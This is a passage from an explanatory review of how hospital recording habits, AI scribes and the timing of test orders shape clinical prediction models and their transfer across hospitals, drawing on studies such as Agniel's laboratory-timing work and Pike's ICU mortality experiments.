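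Research databases can lack many measurements that hospitals took. *Data quality considerations for evaluating COVID-19 treatments using real world data* (Sidky, Young and colleagues, 2023) used a US database that pools records from dozens of health systems. The share of COVID-19 inpatients with at least one recorded temperature ranged from 0% to 100% across 67 contributors, with a median of 41.4%. Hospitals almost certainly took these patients' temperatures. Some contributors stored their data in a format with no place for vital signs, and others lost readings for reasons that Sidky and colleagues could not always identify.

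The study kept only 15 of the 67 contributing health systems, and 43,462 of 307,193 patients. Even in this group, 57% of patients had no creatinine result (a basic test of kidney function) and 65% had no white blood cell count. Such filtering makes sense in a study of treatments, but it can make a prediction model seem to transfer better than it does, because a model that works at the 15 health systems with the most complete data has not been tested at the other 52.

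### What clinicians write down

*Heterogeneity in outcome assessment for inflammatory bowel disease in routine clinical practice* (Razanskaite, Kallis and colleagues, 2021) compared what clinicians and patients discussed in consultations with what the patients' records contained at six hospitals in North West England. One observer, a doctor training in gastroenterology, sat in on 102 consultations with 24 clinicians, recorded the conversations, and later searched each patient's record for what they had discussed. The study focused on two key symptoms for each disease: stool frequency and abdominal pain for Crohn's disease, and stool frequency and blood in the stool for ulcerative colitis.

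| | Discussed in the consultation | Written in the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stool frequency | 88% | 78% |
| Abdominal pain | 80% | 57% |
| Blood in stool | 73% | 58% |
| Both key symptoms, all clinicians | 81% | 71% |
| Both key symptoms, doctors | 75% | 58% |
| Both key symptoms, nurses | 94% | 91% |

Clinicians covered abdominal pain in 82 consultations, including those where the patient reported no pain, but recorded it in only 58. At least 24 of the 44 records that did not mention it therefore came from consultations where the subject had come up. Reading a blank as "not asked" would have been wrong more than half the time, and reading it as "no pain" would have been a guess.

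Razanskaite and colleagues also reviewed 909 records that 127 clinicians had made for the same patients. The odds that a record contained both key symptoms were about seven times as high after a nurse's consultation as after a doctor's (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 14.8). Differences between clinicians accounted for 26% of the variation and differences between patients for 17%, while the rest was unexplained. In interviews, clinicians said that they adapted their questions to their first impression of how well the patient was, so their choice of questions contains information about the patient. A clinic where nurses do most of the follow-up will probably have fuller records than one where doctors do it. The hospitals' level of digital development made no clear difference to whether clinicians recorded both symptoms.

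*Wound care practices across two acute care settings* (Gillespie, Walker and colleagues, 2019) compared care and records at two large hospitals in Queensland, Australia. Trained nurses watched colleagues care for 257 surgical wounds and then checked the same patients' records. The hospitals differed significantly in only two of nine care practices, but in all ten items of documentation. Nurses recorded the type of wound in 38% of cases at one hospital and 49% at the other. Nurses at the first hospital wrote on paper, which staff then scanned. Those at the second used integrated electronic forms and often filled in little because each section took time to complete.

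This comes close to showing that similar care can leave different records, but the patients also differed. The second hospital had more acutely ill patients, and many had simple wounds or orthopaedic operations, after which nurses normally leave the dressing alone for up to five days. Some of the items did not apply to these patients. Gillespie and colleagues also used different observers at each hospital, and the nurses knew someone was watching.

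Software may cause even larger differences. *The Relationship Between Electronic Health Record System and Performance on Quality Measures* (Hammam, Izadi and colleagues, 2021) covers 314,793 people with rheumatoid arthritis at 220 US rheumatology practices, using a registry that copies data from the practices' records every night. It reports the share of patients who had a standard disease activity score recorded at half or more of their visits in 2018. After adjustment for the type of practice and its patients, the share was 51.4% at practices using the record system NextGen and 5.0% at those using Allscripts. Only eight practices used Allscripts, so the true share for that system could be as high as 29%.

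Much of the gap between record systems came from practices with no scores in the registry. Among the other practices, Hammam and colleagues found no significant differences between systems. NextGen's rheumatology templates have a field for the score, and nearly all NextGen users who answered a follow-up survey relied on such fields. Most practices with other systems wrote the score in the clinical note, where the registry could not easily extract it. Their patients may have had the same assessment. This explanation is plausible, but the study design cannot prove it, because practices that care about recording scores may also choose software that makes this easy.

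### AI scribes

Many clinicians now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. In *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups at two academic health systems in Massachusetts. They matched visits by the patient's age, sex, race and earlier depression diagnosis. The language model GPT-4o rated the symptoms in each note from 0 to 10. The table gives its ratings for the group of symptoms that includes anxiety and feelings of loss, one of six groups.

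| | AI scribe | Human scribe | No scribe, same period | No scribe, previous year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length of note (characters) | 13,629 | 16,252 | 7,932 | 7,489 |
| Average rating for symptoms such as anxiety | 2.05 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| Visits with a depression diagnosis code | 9% | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Average score on the patient's depression questionnaire | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

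Patients' own answers were similar in every group, but notes by AI scribes described more symptoms, and visits with those scribes produced fewer depression codes. A model that uses notes might therefore give higher risk estimates after a clinic adopts a scribe, while a model that uses diagnosis codes might give lower ones. After adjustment for earlier depression and other patient characteristics, the odds of a depression code, an antidepressant prescription or a psychiatric referral were 17% lower with an AI scribe than without any scribe in the same period. However, Castro and colleagues had no data on individual clinicians, and those who took up the scribes may already have coded differently.

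Notes can be longer or shorter with AI scribes. In some of the six studies reviewed in *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, notes grew by 30 to 50 words or by 542 characters. In the emergency department described in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, notes were 690 characters shorter with a scribe after adjustment. The direction may depend on how much clinicians wrote before. Emergency notes without an AI scribe averaged 11,087 characters, far more than the primary care notes written without one in Massachusetts.

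*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared AI and clinician notes for the same 18 appointments, so differences between patients could not explain differences in the scores. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 out of 5, compared with 3.94) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 compared with 4.83). With so few pairs, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

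Adoption also varies within a hospital. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, 9 of 40 consultants and 11 of 23 trainees used the scribe when they had access to it. They typically added about 50 words to the draft and deleted almost nothing. One department's notes from a single month can therefore include both AI-drafted notes and notes written without the scribe, depending on who was on duty. Editing also adds variation. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compares drafts and final versions of 71,173 note sections from a California health system to find where clinicians replaced everyday words with medical terms. A program that searches for the medical term could miss the same symptom in an unedited note.

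AI scribes may also change billing data. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco found that physicians who adopted AI scribes generated 5.8% more relative value units, the measure of work behind US Medicare payments, than those who did not. According to Becker's Physician Leadership's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*, the researchers could not tell whether adopters provided more care or documented it more fully. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found a rise in visits billed as complex at six health systems between 2018 and 2024. That study is weaker evidence about scribes because it had no comparison group and US billing rules changed in 2021.

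### Routes through the hospital

Hospitals also differ in the order of events in a patient's care. Process mining reconstructs this order from event logs, which list the activity, time and case (here, the patient) for each event. The simplest method sorts each patient's events by time and counts how often one activity directly follows another. It then draws the frequent transitions as arrows between activities in a diagram.

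Suppose the same five people with pneumonia could go to either of the two invented hospitals from earlier. At Hospital A, a doctor examines them first, orders lactate tests for the three who look ill, and then sends those three to a ward. At Hospital B, nurses draw blood from all five after triage, the initial sorting by urgency, and the doctor sends the same three to a ward.

| Step | Hospital A | Hospital B |
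| --- | --- | --- |
| Triage → lactate test | 0 | 5 |
| Triage → doctor | 5 | 0 |
| Lactate test → doctor | 0 | 5 |
| Doctor → lactate test | 3 | 0 |
| Lactate test → ward | 3 | 0 |
| Doctor → ward | 0 | 3 |
| Doctor → home | 2 | 2 |

The five people have the same outcomes at both hospitals, but a lactate test predicts admission perfectly at Hospital A and not at all at Hospital B. A related technique, conformance checking, replays one hospital's log on another's diagram to find mismatches. None of the five routes through Hospital B would fit Hospital A's diagram, because Hospital A never tests lactate straight after triage.

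Al-Fedaghi (2021), in *Conceptual Model with Built-in Process Mining*, describes how Suriadi and colleagues and Partington and colleagues applied process mining to data from four hospitals. The data covered emergency care activities and came from the systems that tracked patients between wards and managed operating theatres. Suriadi and colleagues excluded transferred patients and cases with too little documentation, compared the hospitals' processes, and looked for groups of patients that could explain the variation. Such grouping helps to separate differences in patients from differences in practice. If two hospitals differ only because one receives more people with heart attacks, heart attack patients should follow much the same routes at both.

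The reconstructed route, however, includes only the steps that were logged. Most hospital systems do not record events for process mining, so analysts have to decide which entries belong together and what activity each one represents. Excluding poorly documented cases may also remove the patients whose care was most rushed. Al-Fedaghi proposes starting instead from one diagram of every step that any of the hospitals might take, and treating each hospital's process as a part of it. In one example, a physician sees patients immediately, without triage. But the log would look the same if nurses triaged patients and never recorded it, so an analyst would need other evidence, such as observation in the department like Razanskaite's in the bowel disease clinics, to tell which had happened.

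## What the ordering and timing of tests predict on their own

Differences in how hospitals order tests can mislead a prediction model only if the orders contain information the model can use. Researchers can measure this information by leaving out the test results and checking how well they can predict what happens to the patient from only whether staff ordered a test, the hour, and the time since the previous test.

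### A normal result at four in the morning

Agniel and colleagues examined what the ordering and timing of 272 types of laboratory test predict on their own. They used the records of 669,452 people who had contact with Brigham and Women's Hospital or Massachusetts General Hospital, both in Boston, between July 2005 and July 2006. The outcome was whether the record listed the patient as alive three years after that period ended, as it did for 95.0% of them.

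About a third of the patients had a white blood cell count during the year, a test doctors use to look for infection and blood disease. Of these, 92.9% survived, compared with about 96.1% of the other patients, a figure calculated from the published totals. The tested patients were older on average, but after adjustment for age, sex and race, their odds of death were still 1.45 times those of untested patients.

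The timing of the test sometimes predicted outcomes better than the result did. In each row of the table, patients with a normal count did worse than, or about as well as, patients with an abnormal count tested at a less worrying time.

| Normal count | Survived | Abnormal count | Survived (low count) | Survived (high count) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tested at 4 a.m. | 85.4% | Tested at 4 p.m. | 93.0% | 91.4% |
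| Tested on a Sunday | 87.8% | Tested on a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% | At least a year after the last count | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, and they rarely repeat a blood count within a day unless something worries them. The timing of a test therefore reflects concerns that the record leaves out, even though the timing itself does not affect the patient's health.

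In October 2018 the journal published a correction to the graph of survival by hour of the day. Agniel and colleagues had labelled the vertical axis from 0 to 1.0 when it should have run from 0.6 to 1.0. Anyone reading the original graph would have estimated survival after a normal 4 a.m. count at roughly 64% instead of 85.4%. The correction does not change the percentages in the text or the conclusions.

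### Timing against results across 272 tests

For each type of test, Agniel and colleagues picked one of the patient's results from the year at random and looked up the previous one, if there was one. They then fitted generalized additive models, which draw a smooth curve for each input and add the curves together. This matters for tests like the white blood cell count, where both very low and very high values are bad. In outline, the competing models were:

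ln(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + f(result) + high or low flag

ln(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + g(hour of order) + day of the week + h(time since last test)

Here p is the chance of survival, the baseline depends on age, sex and race, and f, g and h are the fitted curves. Models for two consecutive tests used either both results or the hour and day of each test. Models for a single test did not include the time between tests.

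Agniel and colleagues first checked whether having had a test, regardless of its result, was associated with survival. It was for 233 of the 272 tests, after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. For 211 tests, the patients who had them were more likely to die, and the odds of death were among the highest for blood gases, a test of oxygen and acidity used mostly in the very ill. For the other 22, the tested patients were more likely to survive. These included cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen, which the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. With so many patients, even a slight difference can be statistically significant, so some of the 233 associations may be weak.

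Timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of 174 tests (68%) in the models that Agniel and colleagues built from two consecutive tests. They could build these models for 210 types of test, but the 68% excludes 36 types for which neither timing nor results improved on age, sex and race. The result predicted survival better for the remaining 56 tests, including lactate. For 127 of the 174, a model with both timing and results predicted survival better than a model with either alone.

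The advantage of timing also depended on knowing the interval between tests, as the counts of the best single input show.

| Best single input, added to age, sex and race | One test (248 types) | Two consecutive tests (210 types) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the result | 106 | 56 |
| High or low flag | 20 | 12 |
| Hour of the day | 104 | 47 |
| Day of the week | 14 | 7 |
| Time since the previous test | not available | 76 |
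| None | 4 | 12 |

With one test, an input from the result predicted better for 126 types of test, and an input from the clock or calendar predicted better for 118. With two tests, timing predicted better for 130 types and the result for 68. The strongest evidence that timing is predictive therefore concerns how soon doctors repeat a test. For readmission to hospital within 30 days, timing predicted better than the result for 56 of 70 tests, but the best single input was most often the hour of the day.

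Agniel and colleagues kept their models simple, using one type of test at a time and no diagnoses or drugs, because they wanted to compare two kinds of information, not to predict death well. Evidence of a doctor's worry might add much less to a model that already has the patient's full history. They identified deaths mainly by matching patients' details to a national death register, and errors in those details cause missed matches. If staff recorded the details of frequently tested patients more carefully, matching would have found more of their deaths, which would exaggerate the link between testing and dying.

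Agniel and colleagues pooled data from the two hospitals and did not test the models anywhere else. They warn that such a model might be useful only where it was built. Early-morning blood draws vary widely across Ontario's hospitals, which suggests why a model might not transfer.

### How often, and how far apart

Agniel and colleagues review earlier studies that found similar signals on a smaller scale. Hripcsak and Albers found that patients with kidney failure were more likely than healthier patients to have creatinine measured between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. In another study, patients whose nurses recorded vital signs more often were more likely to have a cardiac arrest, and researchers later built a bedside warning system based on nurses' charting. By contrast, the timing of diagnosis codes had relatively little predictive value, possibly because staff assign many codes after the event.

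Pivovarov and colleagues (2014) studied the timing of 70 laboratory tests in about 14,000 patients and showed that the interval between consecutive measurements adds information to the value. If a patient's previous creatinine test was six hours ago, somebody is probably watching for a sudden change, whereas the same result after a gap of a year suggests a check-up. An analyst can use the intervals to separate these two kinds of patient instead of pooling their results.

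Hripcsak and Albers studied 24 laboratory tests and found that ordering patterns differ between clinical contexts, such as a hospital admission and day surgery. Later work by Hripcsak and Levine showed that different contexts can produce similar patterns for different reasons, so the patterns don't separate contexts perfectly.

The time between different measurements also matters, especially when researchers decide whom to study. *Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* uses a cohort of patients at the US Department of Veterans Affairs who had a cholesterol test between 2002 and 2007. The researchers included only patients with a blood pressure reading within 30 days of that test, because their earlier work had shown that this limits potential bias. One likely reason is that cholesterol and blood pressure measurements taken together come from a routine check, while readings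 many months apart may come from visits for unrelated complaints.

Selecting only patients with plenty of data can introduce bias. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia at an academic medical centre and two affiliated hospitals. Anaesthetists grade patients' general health on a standard scale, which gives a measure of illness that doesn't depend on the number of tests. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease that constantly threatens their lives, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients in class 1, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. A prediction model trained only on patients with plenty of data would therefore learn from a group that is sicker than the hospital's patients as a whole.

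### Orders against results in MIMIC-IV

A 2026 preprint compares the two kinds of information with modern methods, using 305,732 admissions in MIMIC-IV. The researchers trained one model on test-ordering patterns, one on laboratory values and vital signs, and one on both. Their main method was LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The table gives the AUROC on 45,805 admissions held out of training.

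| Outcome | Share of all admissions | Ordering patterns | Values | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death in hospital | 2.3% | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.934 |
| Sepsis | 8.6% | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.926 |
| Acute kidney injury | 27.7% | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.888 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 21.6% | 0.702 | 0.705 | 0.705 |

A model given no laboratory results ranked patients nearly as well as one given them. The same was true of two other methods. With logistic regression, ordering patterns predicted sepsis slightly better than the values did (0.902 against 0.897). Simple summaries of ordering captured most of the signal. A neural network given the number of measurements in each four-hour block improved on them by 0.006 for death and not at all for sepsis or kidney injury.

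The right-hand column matters as much as the ordering column. Adding orders to values raised the AUROC by at most 0.006, so most of what can be learned about a patient from the orders is already in the values, or in the pattern of which values are present. Neither kind of model used only orders or only values. The ordering models seem to have used some fixed baseline facts about the patient as well as orders, as Agniel and colleagues' models did. The values model for sepsis lost accuracy when the researchers removed flags for antibiotics and similar drugs, so it must have had some information about prescribing.

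A model can rely heavily on test orders even when they add little accuracy. The researchers used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to analyze the combined model's sepsis predictions. In the largest group, whose measured values and ordering both looked abnormal, ordering accounted for 40.6% of the total and the values for 30.3%. If a hospital changed its ordering routine, this model's predictions could go wrong, even though it could have been almost as accurate without the orders.

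The model's uncertainty estimates were also less reliable for patients with the most test orders. They came from conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of possible outcomes (death, survival or both), with a threshold set so that the set contains the true outcome for about 90% of patients overall. For death predictions, the set was right 99.2% of the time in the quarter of patients with the fewest orders, but only 74.1% of the time in the quarter with the most. Setting a separate threshold for each quarter raised the 74.1% to 89.8%, but those thresholds fit the ordering habits of one Boston hospital.

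### Orders placed after the diagnosis

A model is not foreseeing an illness if it relies on orders placed in response to that illness. Once a doctor suspects sepsis, staff take blood cultures, repeat the lactate test and check vital signs more often, so a model that counts these is detecting the doctor's suspicion. Patients who arrive with sepsis will have many of these orders within hours, so even data limited to the start of the stay would include them.

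The preprint partly checks this by retraining the models without the inputs most closely tied to each outcome's definition. The ordering model's AUROC fell from 0.835 to 0.833 for kidney injury without the creatinine counts, and from 0.913 to 0.897 for sepsis without the antibiotic flags.

The kidney result offers limited reassurance. Laboratories usually run creatinine in a panel with sodium, potassium and urea, so the counts for those tests almost exactly match the creatinine count, and deleting the creatinine count alone removes little information. The diagnosis itself also depends on testing, because doctors define acute kidney injury largely by a rise in creatinine, which takes at least two measurements to detect. Patients who had few tests therefore had fewer chances to receive the label. The sepsis check is more convincing because the loss was real but small, but it still includes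 the cultures and repeat tests that staff order after they suspect sepsis. A stricter check would count only orders placed before the first sign that anyone suspected the condition.

### Judgement, routine or both

Test orders can predict a diagnosis for different reasons, even when they are placed well before it. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a 4 a.m. blood test for the patients they are worried about, who include 60% of the severely ill and 5% of the others. At another hospital, a protocol requires the test for everyone on a particular unit, which holds the same shares of each group. The test order has an AUROC of 0.775 at both hospitals. At the second, however, it adds nothing once we know which unit the patient is on, and it would stop being predictive as soon as the hospital extended the protocol to every ward.

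Comparing patients within the same setting helps to tell these cases apart. Agniel and colleagues found that whether a patient was an inpatient explained some, but not all, of the link between the hour of a blood count and survival. The rest could come from clinicians' judgement or from finer routines, such as those of individual wards. Biology may contribute too, since some blood levels vary over the day. A routine can also reflect an earlier judgement, such as the decision to place a patient on the unit with the 4 a.m. protocol.

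The 2026 researchers divided their test set by time of admission and found similar AUROCs for day and night and for weekdays and weekends. They concluded that the signal was not mainly an artefact of admission timing or staffing. The result supports this, but it doesn't rule out the effect of a protocol that applies around the clock, which could also produce similar AUROCs. The ordering model was slightly worse at ranking deaths among weekend admissions (0.892, against 0.910 on weekdays), while the values model barely changed (0.930 against 0.933), but the difference is within the range of chance.

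They made a similar argument about chronic illness, because the ordering model did just as well among the 84% of patients with no recorded long-term conditions. But only 6.4% of admissions had diabetes recorded, although the patients' median age was 61 and about one in ten US adults has the diagnosis. Many of the supposedly healthy patients probably had conditions that the data missed.

Evidence from other hospitals could separate judgement from routine better, though not cleanly. The preprint includes 108,324 stays at 206 eICU hospitals, for testing the MIMIC-trained models without retraining, and 118,385 visits to Stanford's emergency department from the MC-MED database. The Stanford data has its own held-out test visits, which suggests that a new model was trained there. Training on Stanford's data can show that orders predict outcomes in a second emergency department, but not that a model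 transfers to it. One of the outcomes recorded at Stanford was hospital admission, and doctors often order a set of tests because they have already decided to admit a patient.

The eICU test changes the patients as well as the hospital. Only 21% of the MIMIC admissions included any intensive care, and 2.3% ended in death, compared with 8.8% of the eICU stays. Kidney injury is normally more common in intensive care than on ordinary wards, yet the recorded rate was 12.4% in eICU and 27.7% in MIMIC. The two databases must have captured the condition differently, so a kidney injury model might have done badly on eICU because the label was different.

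## Experiments that separate measurement patterns from patient physiology

When a model loses accuracy at a new hospital, the patients, labels and routines have usually all changed at once. Researchers can narrow down the cause by building several versions of the model, with and without observation features, and testing them all on the same new patients. Because the hospital's other peculiarities are the same for every version, a gap between versions must be related to their inputs. Such experiments test the causal argument of Lasko and colleagues that local routines affect a model partly through the choice of what to measure.

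### Boston and Memphis

In 2021, researchers at Harvard and three other US institutions used this design to predict which patients would soon need vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure when intravenous fluids are not enough. They used data from ICU admissions at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston from 2008 to 2012 and admissions at Methodist LeBonheur Healthcare in Memphis, Tennessee, from 2016 to 2018. They separated the Memphis ICU data from the general ward data and excluded patients who received vasopressors in the first six hours.

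The two hospitals tested lactate at very different rates. The last three rows of the table can be calculated from the two testing rates above them.

| | Boston ICUs | Memphis ICUs | Memphis wards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admissions | 12,999 | 2,137 | 59,750 |
| Patients who started vasopressors | 11.5% | 12.4% | 0.9% |
| Lactate test in first 24 hours, if they started vasopressors | 84.6% | 19.6% | 8.9% |
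| Lactate test in first 24 hours, if they never did | 63.3% | 9.9% | 0.9% |
| A test multiplies the odds of vasopressors by | 1.3 | 2.0 | 10 |
| No test multiplies the odds by | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| AUROC of the lactate flag alone | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Doctors in the Boston and Memphis ICUs gave vasopressors to almost the same share of patients, yet patients who never needed them were over six times as likely to have a lactate test in Boston as in Memphis. The flag for whether a patient had the test also means different things at the two sites. Most patients in the Boston ICUs had the test, so a missing test was informative and cut the odds of needing vasopressors by more than half. In the Memphis ICUs, where a lactate test was rare and alarming, having one doubled the odds and not having one changed them very little.

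The table counts the whole first day, so it includes some tests done after the drugs had started and overstates how well a test predicts the drugs. Differences in recording may also explain part of the gap. Blood gas machines often measure lactate too, and if the Memphis data lacked those results, 10% understates how often staff there knew the value. This hardly matters for a model, because the value is missing from its input either way.

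The researchers built three kinds of logistic regression model, fitting each kind separately for every lead time from one to twelve hours before the drugs began. The values-only model used age and 30 vital signs and laboratory results, each entered as the latest value and its square, so that both very low and very high readings could raise the risk. Missing results were filled in with normal values. The indicator-only model used 35 yes/no flags for whether staff had measured something in the past hour, in the past eight hours, or at all. The combined model used both sets of inputs. For patients who never received the drugs, the researchers used a random moment in the stay in place of the time the drugs began.

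The combined model always did best in the setting where it was trained. Four hours ahead, its AUROC was 0.889 for the Boston ICUs, 0.822 for the Memphis ICUs and 0.862 for the Memphis wards. These figures deserve little weight because the researchers calculated them on the training patients, which favours the model with the most inputs.

Within six hours of the start of treatment, the Boston indicator-only model ranked Boston patients about as well as the values-only model did, but in Memphis it often did no better than chance. The combined Boston model beat the values-only Boston model in 2 of 24 comparisons in Memphis (twelve lead times in each of two groups of patients). When the researchers moved models between the Memphis ICUs and the Memphis wards, the combined model beat the values-only model in 21 of 24. Neighbouring lead times share most of their patients, so these are far fewer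 than 24 independent trials, but the contrast is large.

The flags carried over between ward and ICU patients in Memphis, who differed greatly in how ill they were, but not between the Boston and Memphis ICUs, where patients needed vasopressors about equally often. If the flags failed to carry over mainly because the patients were different, one would expect the opposite.

The comparison also mixes differences in routines with other differences between the hospitals. The Boston records are several years older, 53.7% of the Memphis patients were African American compared with 9.5% in Boston, and the Boston ICU patients were sicker on a standard score. The outcome is also a treatment decision, and doctors in Memphis may start vasopressors at a different blood pressure from doctors in Boston. That would reduce the performance of every version of the model, including the one without flags.

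### Flags that repair the other weights

Models based on physiological values also transferred imperfectly. In six cases, an input to the values-only models had statistically significant weights with opposite signs in two patient groups. All six involved the Boston model. The strangest was mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries. Low pressure is the usual reason for giving vasopressors, but the Boston values-only model associated it with lower risk. In the combined models only two reversals remained, and the Boston model associated low pressure with higher risk.

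I̶t may not mean much that every reversal involved Boston.

Boston had 1,499 patients who received the drugs, compared with 265 in the Memphis ICUs and 539 on the wards. A weight estimated from more cases reaches statistical significance more easily, and the researchers did not correct for the number of weights they compared. The repaired blood pressure curve is better evidence than the number of significant weights because it makes medical sense.

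Adding a flag for whether a test was done can correct the weight a model gives to the test's result. In an invented example, a hospital measures lactate in 200 of 1,000 patients and finds it raised in 100 of them. The model fills in a normal value for the other 800. Of the untested patients, 2% later need vasopressors, compared with 10% of those with a normal result and 20% of those with a raised one. Without a flag, the model cannot distinguish the 800 untested patients from the 100 with a normal result. Only 2.9% of those 900 need vasopressors, so a raised lactate seems to multiply the odds of needing them by 8.4. Among tested patients, it multiplies the odds by 2.25. With a flag, the model gives lactate this smaller weight and attributes the rest of the difference to being tested.

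This suggested another approach, which the researchers tried after seeing their main results. They trained the combined model, then ignored its flags when predicting for patients elsewhere. For the Boston models tested in Memphis, this version consistently beat the full combined model and often beat the model trained on values alone. For the models trained in Memphis, the differences were smaller, and the full combined model typically did best. Ignoring the flags may have helped the Boston models more because their flags had the strongest signal of the three groups, so there was more influence from local habits to remove.

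Ignoring the flag leaves every patient with the baseline risk of someone who was never tested, an error that ranking scores do not measure. In the invented example, a patient with a raised lactate would get a predicted risk of 4.4% instead of 20%. A hospital that imported such a model would have to recalibrate it before using its probabilities.

### From one hospital to 204

The 2021 experiment had only one destination outside Boston, and its models used only the latest value of each measurement. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) used many more hospitals and tested whether observation features improve a model that already has the patient's measurements over time.

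The task was to predict, 48 hours after admission to intensive care, whether the patient would die in hospital. Pike defined sets of inputs that build on one another.

| Set | Approximate number of inputs | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | 40 | The latest value of each measurement, and urine output |
| R2 | 325 | Summaries of severity, trend and variability over the 48 hours |
| R3 | 500 | How often and when staff took measurements |

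For a patient whose creatinine results were 1.1, 1.6 and 2.3 mg/dL, R1 contains the 2.3. R2 adds the doubling since the first test. R3 adds the number of tests, three, and the time since the last one.

Pike trained the models on 7,762 Boston patients whose records came from MetaVision, a bedside system that Beth Israel Deaconess adopted in 2008. Without further tuning, the models then made predictions for 21,682 later patients at that hospital and for 43,878 eICU patients at 204 hospitals. The table's constant-prediction row gives the log loss from assigning every patient the group's average death rate.

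| | Later Boston patients | eICU patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log loss, constant prediction | 0.400 | 0.373 |
| Log loss, R1 | 0.298 | 0.309 |
| Log loss, R2 | 0.284 | 0.294 |
| Log loss, R3 | 0.279 | 0.295 |
| AUROC, R1 | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| AUROC, R2 | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| AUROC, R3 | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trajectories improved predictions in both Boston and eICU. Going from R1 to R2 lowered log loss by 0.01446 in eICU (95% confidence interval 0.01202 to 0.01701), slightly more than in Boston. R2 performed better than R1 in 91.1% of the 79 hospitals with enough patients and deaths for a reasonable comparison. Pike also retrained both models on 30 random resamples of the Boston patients, and R2 performed better each time.

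Observation features lowered log loss by a further 0.00564 in Boston, but in eICU they changed it by +0.00106 (−0.00087 to +0.00355), which is consistent with either a small benefit or a small harm. When Pike weighted each hospital equally, rather than each patient, R3 was worse than R2 by 0.00341, with an interval that excluded zero. R3 beat R2 at 57.0% of the 79 larger hospitals, at 48.0% of all hospitals, and in 11 of the 30 retrainings. At a particular new hospital, the extra inputs therefore seem about as likely to hurt as to help.

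The later Boston patients also count as a different site. Models trained on records from CareVue, the hospital's previous bedside system, showed a similar pattern when Pike tested them on MetaVision patients. The habits behind the observation features apparently persisted through the change of software and several years of staff turnover. This matches the 2021 result, in which flags transferred between the wards and ICUs of one Memphis health system.

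R2 reflects how often the nurse took readings as well as the patient's physiology, because it includes summaries such as the maximum. The highest of 20 readings tends to be higher than the highest of five, by about 0.7 standard deviations if the readings vary randomly around a steady level. Pike also had to drop ventilator data and the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score of consciousness, from the comparison with eICU because the databases recorded them too differently. Both matter for survival. Staff watch ventilated and unconscious patients more closely, so observation features may have supplied some of the missing information. R3 would then look more useful than it would be in a model that included the dropped variables.

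### Training on many hospitals

Observation features could fail in eICU because they contain little information there, or because the Boston models had learned relationships that don't hold there. To find out which, Pike trained models on eICU itself. The table shows how much log loss changed when observation features were added to trajectories. Negative numbers mean the features helped.

| Trained on | Tested on | Change from R2 to R3 |
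| --- | --- | --- |
| Boston, 7,762 patients | Later Boston patients | −0.00564 |
| Boston, 7,762 patients | eICU | +0.00106 |
| eICU | eICU hospitals left out of training | −0.00402 |
| eICU, all 54,787 patients | Boston, MetaVision patients | −0.00541 |
| eICU, all 54,787 patients | Later Boston patients | −0.00381 |
| eICU, 7,762 patients | Boston, MetaVision patients | −0.00844 |
| eICU, 7,762 patients | Later Boston patients | −0.00202 |

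A model trained on many hospitals could use this information both at hospitals outside its training set and in Boston. The size of the training set does not explain this, because the benefit persisted when Pike cut the eICU sample to 7,762 patients with a similar death rate. Adding the later Boston patients to the original Boston training set produced no clear benefit in eICU.

Pike suggests that variety of practice in the training data matters more than the number of patients. When 7,762 patients are spread over 205 hospitals, each hospital has an average of 38. A model weight that reflects one hospital's 4 a.m. blood round improves predictions for about 38 patients and worsens them for many others, so training is unlikely to keep it. The model instead learns what frequent measurement means at most hospitals, which is probably that someone is worried about the patient.

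This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Pike points out that the databases differ in patients, care and variable definitions as well as in the variety of their routines. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, found that the distributions of demographic data, vital signs and laboratory results differ significantly even among hospitals in one database. A model trained on 205 hospitals has therefore also learned from a wider range of patients, which alone might make its weights more stable.

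The tests in Boston are also weaker evidence than they look, since both groups of patients come from one hospital. When the Boston models were tested at the larger eICU hospitals, observation features helped at 57% of them, so a gain at a single hospital is not surprising. The result for the left-out eICU hospitals is stronger evidence because it covers many hospitals. But these hospitals all belonged to the same remote monitoring programme, so their recording habits may be more alike than those of hospitals outside it.

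### Taking measurements away

Hospitals differ in many ways at once, so Pike also altered the records directly. Pike left the models unchanged, deleted measurements from each patient's 48-hour record, and recalculated all the inputs. To separate the effect of timing from that of quantity, Pike kept about a quarter of each patient's measurements, selected in one of three ways: at random, by taking the most recent, or by spreading them over the whole period. In a separate test, Pike compared deleting all measurements from the last 12 hours with deleting the same number at random.

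| Boston models tested on altered eICU records | Change in log loss, R2 | Change in log loss, R3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
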